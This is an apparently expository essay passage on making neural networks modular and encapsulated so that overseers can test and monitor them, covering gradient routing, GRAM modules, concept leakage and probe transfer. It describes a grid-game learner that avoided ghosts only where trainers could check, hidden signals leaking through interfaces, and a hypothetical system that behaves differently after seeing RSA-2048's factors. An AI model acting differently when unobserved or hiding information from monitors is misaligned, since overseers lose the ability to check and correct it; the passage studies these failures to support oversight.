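The most indirect method adds a term to the quantity that training minimises. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, divided the neurons on each side of a layer into matching clusters and rewarded the network for keeping its weight inside them. If $W_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, their measure of clusterability is

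$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}, \qquad L = L_{\text{CE}} - \lambda C.$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual loss for wrong predictions, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight clustering gets relative to accuracy. With four equal clusters, random weights would give a $C$ of about 0.25.

The researchers cut each layer into equal blocks of neighbouring neurons, usually four, rather than searching for natural clusters, and let training adapt the network to them. In Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, two rounds of further training raised $C$ from 0.24 to 0.97. A one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113 (sums wrap around to 0 at 113) still solved its task completely when every component was fully clustered.

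Clustering also made circuits smaller. A circuit is the set of connections left after a program removes those the network doesn't need to give a particular answer. In a classifier of small photographs, circuits from ordinary training had 61 per cent more parameters on average than circuits from the clustered version. An engineer who wanted to know why the clustered network answered "truck" would therefore have noticeably fewer parameters to examine. The penalty targets only a tiny share of that network's connections, so deleting those alone could not explain the difference.

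But the clusters were no more specialised than arbitrary blocks of an ordinary network. In the clustered photograph classifier, one cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but blocks of the unclustered classifier also specialised in particular classes. On chemistry questions, neither the clustered nor the unclustered version of Google's language model Gemma-1B had specialised clusters, and the clustered version performed worse. Golechha and colleagues conclude that performance did not fall overall, which is hard to reconcile with their result for Gemma.

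A high $C$ also does not rule out a leak. The leaky estimator from the earlier example computed $0.7q + 0.3p - 0.2r$, where $r$ indicated whether the planner preferred the supplier. If only $q$ and $p$ belong to its cluster, $C$ is $0.58/0.62$, or about 0.94. Shrinking the weight on $r$ to $-0.02$ raises $C$ above 0.999, but the planner's preference still lowers the forecast by 2 pence. Because the measure squares each weight, the pressure to shrink a connection fades as the connection weakens, so training does little to remove what remains.

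The researchers clustered only the feed-forward layers in the language models, so attention could still carry outside information to a cluster. The method limits connections within a layer but not the information a cluster can receive.

### Making long connections expensive

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, got closer to that. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. They gave each neuron a position on a flat map and charged the network for each connection according to its length and strength:

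$$L_{\text{cc}} = \lambda \sum_{i,j} \log\bigl((d_{ij} - d_s)\,|w_{ij}| + 1\bigr).$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two neurons, $w_{ij}$ is the weight connecting them, and the constant $d_s$ sets how much length matters relative to strength. During training, the program also swapped neurons' positions within a layer whenever that lowered the penalty, so neurons that worked together tended to end up side by side. The researchers then set the weakest weights to exactly zero, which the squared measure tends not to do, and trained the network a little longer without the penalty.

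The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and played three games on small grids. In the first, the player had to reach a goal without hitting three moving obstacles. The second was a three-dimensional version of the first, and in the third the player had to walk to the correct one of two keys. Each network developed separate modules for moving along different axes.

The researchers checked what the modules did by changing their weights. In one network for the key game, they disabled the up-down module by setting all its weights to −50. Up and down moves became 95 per cent rarer, which showed that the module controlled vertical movement. Those moves now ended in success 9 times for every failure, down from 37. Reversing the signs of the module's weights instead did far more harm, leaving one success for every 103 failures.

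At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, success rates fell by 11.4 per cent in the obstacle game, 12.5 per cent in its three-dimensional version and 0.8 per cent in the key game. Training took 17 per cent longer on average. But the finished networks had at least about 90 per cent fewer parameters, so they take less compute to run and are easier to read.

With stronger penalties, the modules in both obstacle games became fully independent. This is real encapsulation because no connection remained through which one module could receive another's inputs, which an engineer could confirm from the weights. The networks also came to rely more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles' positions. That makes sense, because an obstacle one column to the right blocks a move only if it is also in the player's row. A module that has information only about columns can move the player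 towards the goal but can't detect which obstacles are in the way. In the key game, both modules still used information about which key was the target, however strong the penalty, because neither could do its job without it.

Soligo and colleagues also trained a network to play Pong. Because its connections were sparse, they could see that it relied heavily on its opponent's position, which is a poor guide against any opponent with a different strategy. They retrained the network without that input, and it performed slightly worse. Removing the input strictly limited the information available to the network at run time. This required no special penalty, but someone had to be able to identify the input and remove it.

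### Choosing which weights an example may change

Gradient routing lets the engineer choose what each module will do, whereas with penalties this depends on how training turns out. For each training example, the gradient measures how much a small change in each weight would change the loss, and training normally uses it to adjust all the weights. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed blocking some of these adjustments, depending on the example. A document labelled "virology" might change only the weights set aside for virology, which the engineer could later delete.

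Consider a layer with a general block, whose single weight is $g$, and a virology block, whose single weight is $v$. Both receive the same input $x$, and the layer predicts $(g + v)x$. A refined version of the method, from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, uses these rules:

| Training example | Blocks that run | Weights it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled virology | Both | $v$ |
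| Labelled general | General block only | $g$ |
| Unlabelled | Both | $g$ and $v$ |

If $y$ is the right answer and $\eta$ is the training step size, each weight that is allowed to update grows by $\eta\,(y - \text{prediction})\,x$. Let $x = 1$, $y = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, with both weights, $v$ and $g$, starting at 0. In ordinary training, a single virology example raises both weights to 0.5. The prediction is now correct, but deleting the virology block removes only $v$, and half the knowledge remains in $g$. With routing, three labelled examples raise $v$ to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, while $g$ stays at 0.

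Now suppose a virology document is missing its label. The prediction is already 0.875, so the remaining error is 0.125 and each block gains only 0.0625. Deleting $v$ leaves a general block that has learned about 6 per cent of the answer. If the engineer had instead filtered out the labelled documents and trained an ordinary network on the rest, the same unlabelled document would have raised $g$ to 0.5.

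Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once a block handles a subject well, related examples leave little error for the rest of the network to learn from. They saw something like it in a language model with 303 million parameters. They routed the learning from the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream, and that number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, though they had routed only "California" there.

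Gradient routing controls where the network stores what it learns, but not what a block can read, since both blocks in the example receive all of $x$.

### Diamonds and ghosts

One of Cloud and colleagues' experiments used routing to oversee a reinforcement learner. The learner moved around a five-by-five grid and was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The trainers could tell which of the two it had reached in only some games. The diamond's and ghost's squares each had a flag, visible to the learner, that showed whether the trainers could check that square.

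Training with ordinary reward failed. The trainers penalized the player for reaching a ghost on a square they could check and rewarded it for reaching anything else. The player learned to avoid ghosts on checked squares but to walk to nearby ghosts on unchecked ones.

For the routed version, the researchers used two experts and a gating network that set how much each contributed. When they could see that the player had reached a diamond, they updated only the diamond expert and trained the gate to choose it. They did the same with the ghost expert for ghosts. For games they could not check, they updated everything as usual. After training, they ran the player with the diamond expert alone.

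When checks were rare, this player did better than players trained with other methods, and it still worked to some extent when the trainers could check only 1 per cent of squares. At 5 per cent, it did about as well as the others did with six times as many checks. Discarding the unchecked games didn't work when checks were rare, however long training lasted.

The diamond expert was not encapsulated, though, because both experts received the full state of the grid, including the flags. It therefore had the information it needed to behave differently on unchecked squares. It mostly went for diamonds because of where the learning had accumulated. Engineers could also have removed the flags from its inputs, but the experiment doesn't show what difference that would have made.

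The method also needs a network that still behaves sensibly after engineers remove one of its parts. The researchers acknowledge that this won't always hold, and they found an early example in a language model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 virology-related words to a small group of its neurons. Deleting those neurons damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. Briefly retraining the model on web text restored most of its general ability. After further training on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology text but only 0.03 above on web text.

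### Removing Spanish and biology

Shilov and colleagues found a less damaging way to route gradients, called selective gradient masking. The original method blocks gradients at a layer's activations, which also distorts the gradients reaching earlier layers. Selective gradient masking computes all the gradients normally and then cancels the updates to protected weights. In one comparison on Wikipedia, a model trained with the original method performed about as well at the end of training as a model trained on filtered data did a fifth of the way through.

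Their first test used a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each layer for Spanish, then set those weights to zero after training. To see what happened when labels were missing, they left 20 per cent of the Spanish text unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. The model without its Spanish block knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. They define leakage as the ratio of the two:

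$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007.$$

Filtering would have a leakage of 1, since an ordinary model learns fully from whatever the filter misses.

In the second test, the researchers removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared this with a weak filter, which dropped biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They measured the damage as a compute penalty, which they wanted to be high for biology. A penalty of 38 per cent means ordinary training could have reached the same loss with 38 per cent less computation.

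| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5–6% |

The filtered models improved on general knowledge because the training time saved on biology was used for more text on other subjects. Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter, but it hurt performance on general text more and considerably worsened performance on neighbouring subjects.

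The removal was hard to reverse. When the researchers retrained the model on biology, it needed 92 million tokens to match the loss of an unfiltered model. A strictly filtered model needed the same number, and a weakly filtered model needed slightly fewer. A model treated after training with a method meant to erase knowledge needed only 13 million. However, some of the knowledge came back faster at first than in a weakly filtered model of similar general quality, which suggests that part of the removal was shallow.

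Masking had another drawback for anyone who wants to keep the module and not just delete it. Even with the biology block attached, the model had an 85 per cent compute penalty on biology. A small block had to learn nearly the whole subject while the rest of the network learned none of it. The researchers then enlarged the block and let biology articles update some of the shared weights. This reduced the penalty with the block attached to 30 per cent, but it also made deletion less effective, lowering the penalty after deletion to 88 per cent.

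### Modules that an operator can switch off

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several modules at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds small modules alongside the large feed-forward network in each layer of a transformer. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

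where $E_1$ is the large shared network, called the core, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 if the operator has switched that part on and 0 otherwise. Unlike a mixture-of-experts model, GRAM has no learned router. Labels choose the modules during training, and the operator chooses them afterwards. A company could switch on virology for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else.

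In a small model trained on children's stories, one module specialised in stories about aliens. The researchers gave the model an opening in which a boy wakes to a strange whirring outside. In the model's continuation, the boy found a small alien in the yard when the module was on, and tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

The more realistic models had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language. At 800 million parameters, one GRAM model came close to matching five models trained separately on filtered data, using a fifth of the computation. Switching on all four modules did not noticeably reduce performance, although the model had never trained in that configuration. Another method trains small add-on weights after the general model is finished, using the same amount of computation as GRAM. It did about as well with one module on but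 worse with several.

Isolation reduced performance in the story model, as it had in the Wikipedia model. GRAM has a setting for how often specialist text can update the core as well as its own module. Roland and colleagues measured the effect on the story model with a compute ratio, which is the fraction of its full training that an ordinary model would need to match the GRAM model's loss. A ratio of 1 means equal performance.

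| What the researchers tested | Specialist text never updates the core | Specialist text always updates the core |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| A topic with its module on | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| A topic with its module off | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| The same topic after brief retraining | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The model performed best when the core learned everything, but switching off a module then removed little, and brief retraining recovered nearly all of what was lost. The researchers settled on letting specialist text update the core 30 to 50 per cent of the time.

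Switching on a module that never saw general text during training disrupts the core. But when the researchers switched on a random module for every batch of general text, the core came to rely on the modules, and its compute ratio fell to 0.79 with all of them off.

GRAM also worked well when some labels were missing. In a 400-million-parameter model with labels on only half the text, its compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. On general text, its ratio was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering. Absorption would explain the difference, but the researchers have not tested this directly.

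### A virology module that reads everything

Every module in GRAM receives $h_{\text{in}}$, the whole vector entering that part of the layer, so like an ordinary expert it can use whatever attention has copied there. A virology module is defined by the text that shaped its weights. Selective gradient masking and EMO, which restricts each document to a pool of experts, leave the same access open. Nobody has tested such a module by holding its declared inputs fixed while changing the rest of the residual stream.

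One fix is to let a module read only part of the stream, by computing $E_i(P h_{\text{in}})$, where $P$ sets the forbidden numbers to zero. In the earlier example with four experts, the vector $(2, 1)$ held a supplier's quote and a manager's praise. If $P$ keeps only the first number, the module receives $(2, 0)$. But if an earlier layer has already subtracted the praise from the quote, the first number is 1 and still depends on the praise. A reliable barrier would have to start at the first layer and give the module its own stream, separate from all the information it should not receive.

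Such an estimator could share much less of what the rest of the network had learned. Results for DEMix, an older design with a separate feed-forward expert for each subject and no shared core, suggest how much this might hurt performance. In the story experiments of Roland and colleagues, DEMix's compute ratio was only 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on the specialist topics it was meant to keep. Each expert had to learn basic language again, some from very little text. The comparison is limited, because DEMix was not encapsulated either, and an estimator that reads only tables of prices would need less language than a model that writes stories. Still, much of the performance lost to a barrier may come from losing shared skills rather than the facts it blocks.

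### Does the cost grow with the model?

The available evidence suggests that storing specialist knowledge in separate modules does not reduce general performance more as models grow. Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping the specialist text at 1 per cent of the general text. At every size, general performance stayed close to that of models trained on filtered data, and switching off modules removed more specialist knowledge from larger models. The researchers suspect that small models learn mostly general features of language from any text, so leaving out virology text makes less difference to them.

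Shilov and colleagues likewise found that leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is an encouraging sign that larger models may tolerate missing labels better, but they measured the extra compute that masking requires at only one model size, 254 million parameters.

The GRAM results at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters come from one run each. At 5 billion, the virology module did better than expected from the trend, probably because the researchers changed how they combined updates at that size without readjusting how often the model saw specialist text. The modules also take up memory. At 800 million parameters, the four modules added about 197 million parameters, although each one needs to run only when someone wants it. Even the largest of these models is small by commercial standards.

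None of this measures how much performance a language model loses through encapsulation. The closest figures are the losses of 0.8 to 12.5 per cent in the grid games, where the networks had 64 hidden neurons. The favourable trend for storage may not hold for a barrier on information, because a larger model can make better use of a stray fact, such as the email about the warehouse fire, and so may lose more when that fact is withheld.

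### From topics to goals

Topics and languages are easy to separate because each has its own vocabulary and a whole document usually has one label. When Roland and colleagues switched off the virology module, the loss on an example sentence rose mainly on words such as "latency" and "viral" and hardly at all on grammar. Armstrong and colleagues found that ordinary training already separates languages much more sharply than academic subjects, so Spanish may have been an especially easy case.

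The hospital's purchasing agent would be harder to divide this way because its estimator, planner and reporter might all work from the same email about gloves, in the same vocabulary. Labeling that email "purchasing" would not indicate which weights should be trained to forecast the price and which to choose the order.

The experiment with diamonds and ghosts is the best evidence that routing can separate something like goals. The grid games with long-connection penalties separated horizontal from vertical movement, but both modules served the same goal. Routing worked in the diamonds and ghosts experiment because the trainers could sometimes see which square the player had reached, and because reaching a ghost was always wrong. But an order from the planner's favourite supplier might be biased or might be the best deal available, and the managers would need to know which before they could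 label it. Anyone hoping to gather deception into one module and delete it would face the same shortage of labels.

After learning from text, commercial language models also go through further training, including reinforcement learning, which shapes how they pursue tasks. Roland and colleagues don't know whether that stage would strengthen the separation or weaken it. If an agent learned to favour a supplier during reinforcement learning, with all its modules switched on and no labels on its decisions, nothing in GRAM would keep that preference out of the core.

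## Would modules make a network easier to monitor?

Suppose the hospital accepts the loss of performance and gets a purchasing agent made of encapsulated modules. Its engineers could then test each module alone. If they want to test the estimator in 1,000 kinds of market conditions, and the rest of the agent can be in 500 relevantly different states, an unencapsulated estimator could behave differently in each of the 500,000 combinations. An encapsulated one needs only 1,000 tests, because the state of the rest of the agent can't change its forecast. The engineers could also replace the planner without retesting the estimator.

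Overseers would still have to test the modules together. If the estimator forecasts prices before tax and the planner treats them as including tax, each could pass its own tests while the agent overspent every month. But such mistakes arise at the interface, the channel through which one module passes information to another. The estimator may do thousands of calculations for a forecast but send the planner only a price and a delivery date. If they have no other channel between them, an overseer who logs both values has everything the planner received from the estimator.

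### Why messages might settle into a format

Thane Ruthenis, in *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, argues that researchers who want to understand a network should begin with such channels. Ruthenis gives the example of a customer who can supply various resources and an artist who can make various sculptures. The customer has to specify a sculpture, and the artist has to reply with the resources it requires. If there were only a few of each, they could use numbers, but "1" would have to mean the same sculpture every time. If there were too many sculptures to number, they could describe parts instead, such as how many people to depict and what expression each one has, and those descriptions would also need stable meanings. Anyone who learned the format could then read every message, including orders for sculptures nobody had made before.

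The estimator's message to the planner might similarly contain an item, a price, a date and a measure of uncertainty. If the same activation stood for pounds in one message and days in the next, the planner would order badly, so training would push both modules towards a consistent code. The fields would be unlabelled, and engineers would have to work out which pattern of activations stood for the price. Once they had done that for gloves, they could read the forecasts for syringes too. Ruthenis also expects edits to a message to have fewer side effects than edits to a network's weights. An engineer could raise the forecast price to £20 and see whether the planner changed supplier.

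Ruthenis is most interested in the interface between a network's world model and its planner, but does not expect every interface to use a common format. For instance, a network might also contain many small rules of thumb, and each could learn to read the world model in its own way.

One commenter, who had spent five years reading the source code of the database program MySQL, doubted that networks would have clear modules. One MySQL function has more than 1,500 lines and refers to hundreds of variables, even after 20 years of improvement. The commenter expected training to connect a neuron directly to any other neuron with useful information. Another commenter replied that the function is a small part of the program, that comments in its code divide it into five phases, and that each of its conditions uses only a few variables.

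The reply makes a fair case that messy code can still have structure, but direct connections are a serious problem for an overseer who watches one channel. In a transformer, the planner could read the estimator's intermediate steps directly from the residual stream, and a log of the final forecasts wouldn't include them. Ruthenis gives a good reason for messages between modules to have stable meanings, but not for everything to travel through a single channel, so engineers would have to enforce that themselves.

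### Assembling modules or finding them afterwards

In *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* (2020), Daniel Filan, who led the work on clusters of neurons, explained why he wanted to understand networks this way. He proposed that developers check before deployment whether a system could cause human extinction and whether it might try to. He thought simulated tests could not settle this, because the real world contains situations that nobody can simulate, so developers would have to understand the system's mechanism. He hoped they could adjust training to make the mechanism easier to understand with little loss of performance.

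Rohin Shah, the founder of the Alignment Newsletter, replied under the post that this would cost too much. He estimated that training an image classifier cost about $50, while researchers had spent about ten person-years trying to understand one. At $250,000 per person-year, that is $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training. Shah called this a rough calculation and suggested that including data collection might reduce the ratio by a factor of ten. His estimate is also old, and language models now do some of this work, such as writing descriptions of experts.

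How the work grows with the size of the network matters more. Shah thought it would grow in proportion to size at best, if the network was "nice and modular", and probably faster, because people might not recognise the modules. If engineers can understand modules one at a time, going from 10 modules to 100 means ten times as much work. If they also have to study how every pair interacts, that part of the work grows 110-fold, because the number of pairs rises from 45 to 4,950. Encapsulation and narrow interfaces would keep the total increase closer to tenfold.

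Proportional growth could even make understanding relatively cheaper. A later comment in the exchange used published trends to estimate that the cost of training grows with the number of parameters, $N$, to the power of 1.6. If the cost of understanding is proportional to $N$, then

$$\frac{\text{cost of understanding}}{\text{cost of training}} \propto \frac{N}{N^{1.6}} = N^{-0.6}.$$

For a network 100 times larger, the ratio would fall by a factor of about 16. Shah found the estimate of training costs reasonable but doubted that the work needed to understand a network would grow so slowly.

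Shah also pointed out that the discussion had mixed two plans. In the first, developers build small modules, understand each one and assemble them into larger systems, which is roughly how companies came to understand laptops. In the second, they train a whole network with a penalty that encourages modules and look for the modules afterwards, which Shah compared to explaining a laptop that "fell out of the sky one day". He thought the first plan would produce systems that are easier to understand but less competitive, because it gives up the advantages of training everything together. As a compromise, he suggested training a moderately capable network whole, working out what its modules do, and reusing them to train a more capable one.

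Later experiments partly support his doubts about the second plan. The clustering penalty did not produce specialised modules, and the penalty on long connections produced them only in tiny networks.

For a purchasing agent, the first plan looks practical. The engineers could train the estimator on past prices, test it, freeze its weights, and then train the planner on its forecasts. The estimator wouldn't learn which of its errors mattered most to the planner, so the agent might make slightly worse purchases. But training would never reward the estimator for influencing what the planner bought.

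Filan suggested that once engineers can describe what a module does, they could also train it to fit that description more closely, so that any remaining errors would, with luck, reduce performance instead of causing a disaster. Shah answered that if engineers could run the description fast enough, they could use it in place of the module. He suspected that this would not work very well, because simplified descriptions of complicated systems tend to leave something out.

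### Modules that did somebody else's job

Giving a module a name and a place in the design doesn't ensure that it does the job it is named for. Neural module networks, introduced in 2016, answer a question by running a short program whose steps are small networks. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a picture, the program finds the dogs, picks out the black ones, counts both groups and compares the totals. Training usually rewards only the final answer.

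Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether a network's modules did what their names suggested. People marked the objects that each module should have picked out in 536 examples, and the researchers used F1 to score the modules' choices against those marks. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the program that proposed objects missed some. The network answered 71.2 per cent of the questions correctly, but its modules scored only 0.11.

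One cause was a counting module with access to the image. It could do the finding and filtering itself, so training put little pressure on the other modules to learn those tasks. Another was that the vector for each word could contain information from other words in the phrase. In "red car", the vector for "car" also contained information from "red", so the finding module could look for red cars, which made the filter redundant. In one example, the network failed to find any llamas, apparently because the word "eating" had affected the search and none of the llamas were eating.

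Subramanian and colleagues replaced the counting module with a simpler one that could not use the image's visual features. They then tried removing the words that a module was not supposed to use, and pretraining the finding and filtering modules on examples with correct outputs.

| Version of the network | Correct answers | Module score |
|---|---|---|
| Original counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
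| Simpler counting module | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Simpler counter, other words removed | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Simpler counter, pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Simpler counter with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

This is direct evidence that restricting a module's inputs can help it do the job it is named for. Even the best version, though, reached only about half of the possible score, and its finding module's average ranged from 0.71 for dogs to 0.05 for safety pins. A hospital that had checked its estimator on gloves would therefore know little about how accurate its forecasts were for a rare heart valve.

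A shortcut can weaken the other modules too. In a version that answered questions about text, Subramanian and colleagues included a module that could answer directly and skip the other steps. It raised the network's score from 60.8 to 63.5, but the other modules' outputs matched their labels less well.

Later work has found similar mismatches. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review of systems that answer questions about images, describes a module that prepared data for other modules instead of performing its assigned task. The neurons that researchers labelled "code" in 2026 turned out to matter for mathematical word problems written in ordinary English. Some image models now get their labels automatically. A language model proposes concepts, and another model, CLIP, matches them to pictures. Park (2026) warns in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* that such labels are only as reliable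 as CLIP, which may not reflect what an individual picture contains.

But the researchers found the mismatch only because each module had an output that people could check. An undivided network that answered 71.7 per cent of the same picture questions had no intermediate answers to check. Testing the whole system on harder questions would not have exposed the mismatch either, because the networks with more faithful modules generally did no better on them. The hospital would therefore have to check the estimator's forecasts directly, even if the agent as a whole was buying well.

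### What the labels leave out

A module can work as intended and still pass on more information than its labels describe. Researchers have studied this in concept bottleneck models, which are mostly image classifiers. The first part of such a model scores a picture for concepts that people understand, such as "black wings", and the second part uses those scores to predict, say, the species of a bird. The scores are the interface between the two parts, and each is labeled with its concept.

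In a "soft" model, each score is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the estimator also reports the probability of a glove shortage, and a manager reads both 0.81 and 0.89 as "shortage likely". If the engineers trained the estimator and planner together, the planner might learn to treat 0.81 as a sign that the quote came from one supplier and 0.89 as a sign of another. A field with 100 possible values can carry up to $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits of information, compared with at most one bit for a yes-or-no field.

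Researchers call this concept leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor that has only the true concepts:

$$\Lambda = \max(\text{ACC}_{\text{model}} - \text{ACC}_{\text{best}},\ 0).$$

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a very large leak in a simple set of images. The task was to name an object's shape, and the researchers left a useful property of the image off the list of concepts. They then estimated how much the scores $Z$ revealed about the missing property $N$, beyond what the true concepts $C$ revealed:

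$$\text{leak} = \frac{H(N \mid C) - H(N \mid C, Z)}{H(N)},$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. They also tried a penalty that pushed each score to depend only on its own concept.

| Training method | Leak | Correct shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary soft scores | 28.1% | 99.9% |
| Weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% |

Other models, which passed only yes-or-no concepts to the second part, got about 24 per cent of the shapes right. If that is close to the best possible accuracy using only the listed concepts, the ordinary model's leakage $\Lambda$ was about 76 percentage points. All of these models identified the listed concepts with 100 per cent accuracy, so an overseer who checked only the labels' accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

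The penalty was less effective on more varied pictures. On a standard set of small photographs, its strongest version reduced the leak only from 18.5 to 17.6 per cent, while accuracy fell from 73.8 to 70.5 per cent. Leakage also makes it harder to correct a model by editing its messages, which Ruthenis hoped would be easy. Almudévar and colleagues found that ordinary models could make more mistakes after someone corrected several of their concepts, because overwriting a score also changes any other information it carries.

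Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is worth having, because a list of concepts rarely contains everything a task requires. One of his bird classifiers had 22 labelled concepts and 500 unlabelled numbers. It identified 73.3 per cent of birds correctly, compared with 47.6 per cent for a model designed to avoid leakage, and its concept scores were almost as good. He had also trained it to give the right answer when the true concepts replaced its own scores, and it responded well to corrections. This classifier and the leak-free model shared an average of 4.3 of the five most important inputs for each species, compared with 4.5 for two leak-free models that started from different random weights.

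These results show that a leaky model can be accurate and easy to correct, but they are less reassuring about monitoring, because the extra 26 percentage points came largely from numbers that nobody had labelled. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that users cannot fully reconstruct such a model's reasoning, but replies that an incomplete list of concepts causes this problem even without leakage. The hospital might reasonably prefer a planner that bought slightly worse gloves but whose reasons its managers could read. If the planner needed the extra information, a separate channel marked "unlabelled" would be much better than carrying it in the last decimal places of a price. Almudévar and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for future work.

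Yes-or-no concepts need not reduce accuracy. Park designed a model that learns which concepts tend to occur together, so that correcting one also updates the others. It correctly identified 72.4 per cent of birds, compared with 67.5 per cent for an ordinary soft model, and Park found no leakage in tests. The model got about 4 per cent of the concepts wrong, and in principle mistakes can carry a hidden signal even in a yes-or-no field. For example, a false shortage warning might appear mainly when one supplier is cheapest.

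Engineers can test for leaks directly. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) starts with the concepts least related to the answer and trains two simple classifiers to predict the answer, one from the true concepts and one from the model's scores. If the second classifier is more accurate, the scores contain extra information about the answer. The hospital could run the same test by trying to predict which supplier pays the vendor a commission, first from actual delivery dates and then from the dates in the estimator's messages.

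Encapsulation limits what a leak can contain. An encapsulated estimator cannot reveal the planner's preferences, because it never receives them. It could still encode a supplier's identity in a price if the identity appears in the market data. Training the two modules separately also removes much of the pressure to leak, because the estimator's training does not reward a code that only the planner can use. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, researchers generally agree that leakage is very small in soft models whose two parts were trained independently.

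### A module for one order in 100,000

Some modules may rarely run. Imagine that the purchasing agent has one for product recalls, which it uses on one input in 100,000. If the engineers test the agent on 50,000 random inputs, the probability that this module never runs is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{50{,}000} \approx e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61.$$

They would need about 300,000 random inputs for a 95 per cent chance of running the module even once. If the module made a serious mistake in one of every 100 runs, they would need about 30 million inputs for the same chance of seeing a mistake. Waiting for problems in ordinary use would not help much either, because at 200 orders a day, a recall would come up about once every 500 days.

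An overseer who knows about the module can run it directly. Then 299 trials are enough for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the mistake, provided the test recalls resemble real ones. If the module is encapsulated, the tests also don't have to reproduce the rest of the agent's situation, such as a budget crisis in the same week.

Filan's post gives the extreme example of a system that might behave differently once it saw the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody had been able to factorise it. Testers couldn't include those factors in a simulation, but an engineer who had found the part of the network that produced the new behaviour could switch it on without the factors.

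A module that testing missed can be hard to find. Engineers who assembled an agent from modules have a list of them, and could compare it with a log of which modules ran during testing. Engineers who trained a single network and searched it for modules afterwards have no such list. The study that found separate neurons for language and reasoning started from 46 tasks that researchers chose, and a similar search would miss a module for a task that nobody thought to include.

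### Reading a module after retraining

Overseers may also want to read what happens inside a module. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objected to Carruthers that some monitors can stay the same while a module changes. If engineers retrain the estimator, a program that compares its forecasts with the eventual invoices needs no adjustment, but a probe that reads its internals is less certain to keep working.

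The evidence so far comes from changes to whole language models. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each: a chat model and a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger system. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. A 30-degree rotation alone would leave $\cos 30^\circ \approx 0.87$ of the original separation along the probe's direction, which can easily be enough to tell the two groups apart.

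Tsatsos measured a probe's accuracy as the chance that it scores a random unsafe request higher than a random safe one. On the main test, that chance changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, so the probes worked about as well as before.

Whether a probe keeps working as a model is trained further can depend on where it reads the model's activations and on the type of probe. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for information about a text's authorship before and after the later stages of training. Probes that read the activations at the text itself transferred with little loss. Probes that read them at the position where the model forms its answer transferred only partially, and for one model on newspaper text they hardly worked. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to predict how well a model would do on various tests as its training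 continued. One type of probe kept a score of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance, while another fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

In all these studies, the later model developed from the one the probe was trained on. A replacement estimator trained from scratch might represent a shortage in a completely different direction. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) notes that probes typically need new labelled examples when an unrelated model replaces the old one. It finds that the simplest probes, which use the difference between two groups' average activations, carried over best.

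None of these researchers retrained one module and left the rest of the network unchanged. Ruthenis's argument suggests that with such retraining, probes on the messages should keep working longer than probes inside the module. If the engineers freeze the planner and train a new estimator to work with it, the estimator's internal steps can change freely, but its output has to stay in the format the planner already takes as input. If they retrain both together, the format can change too.

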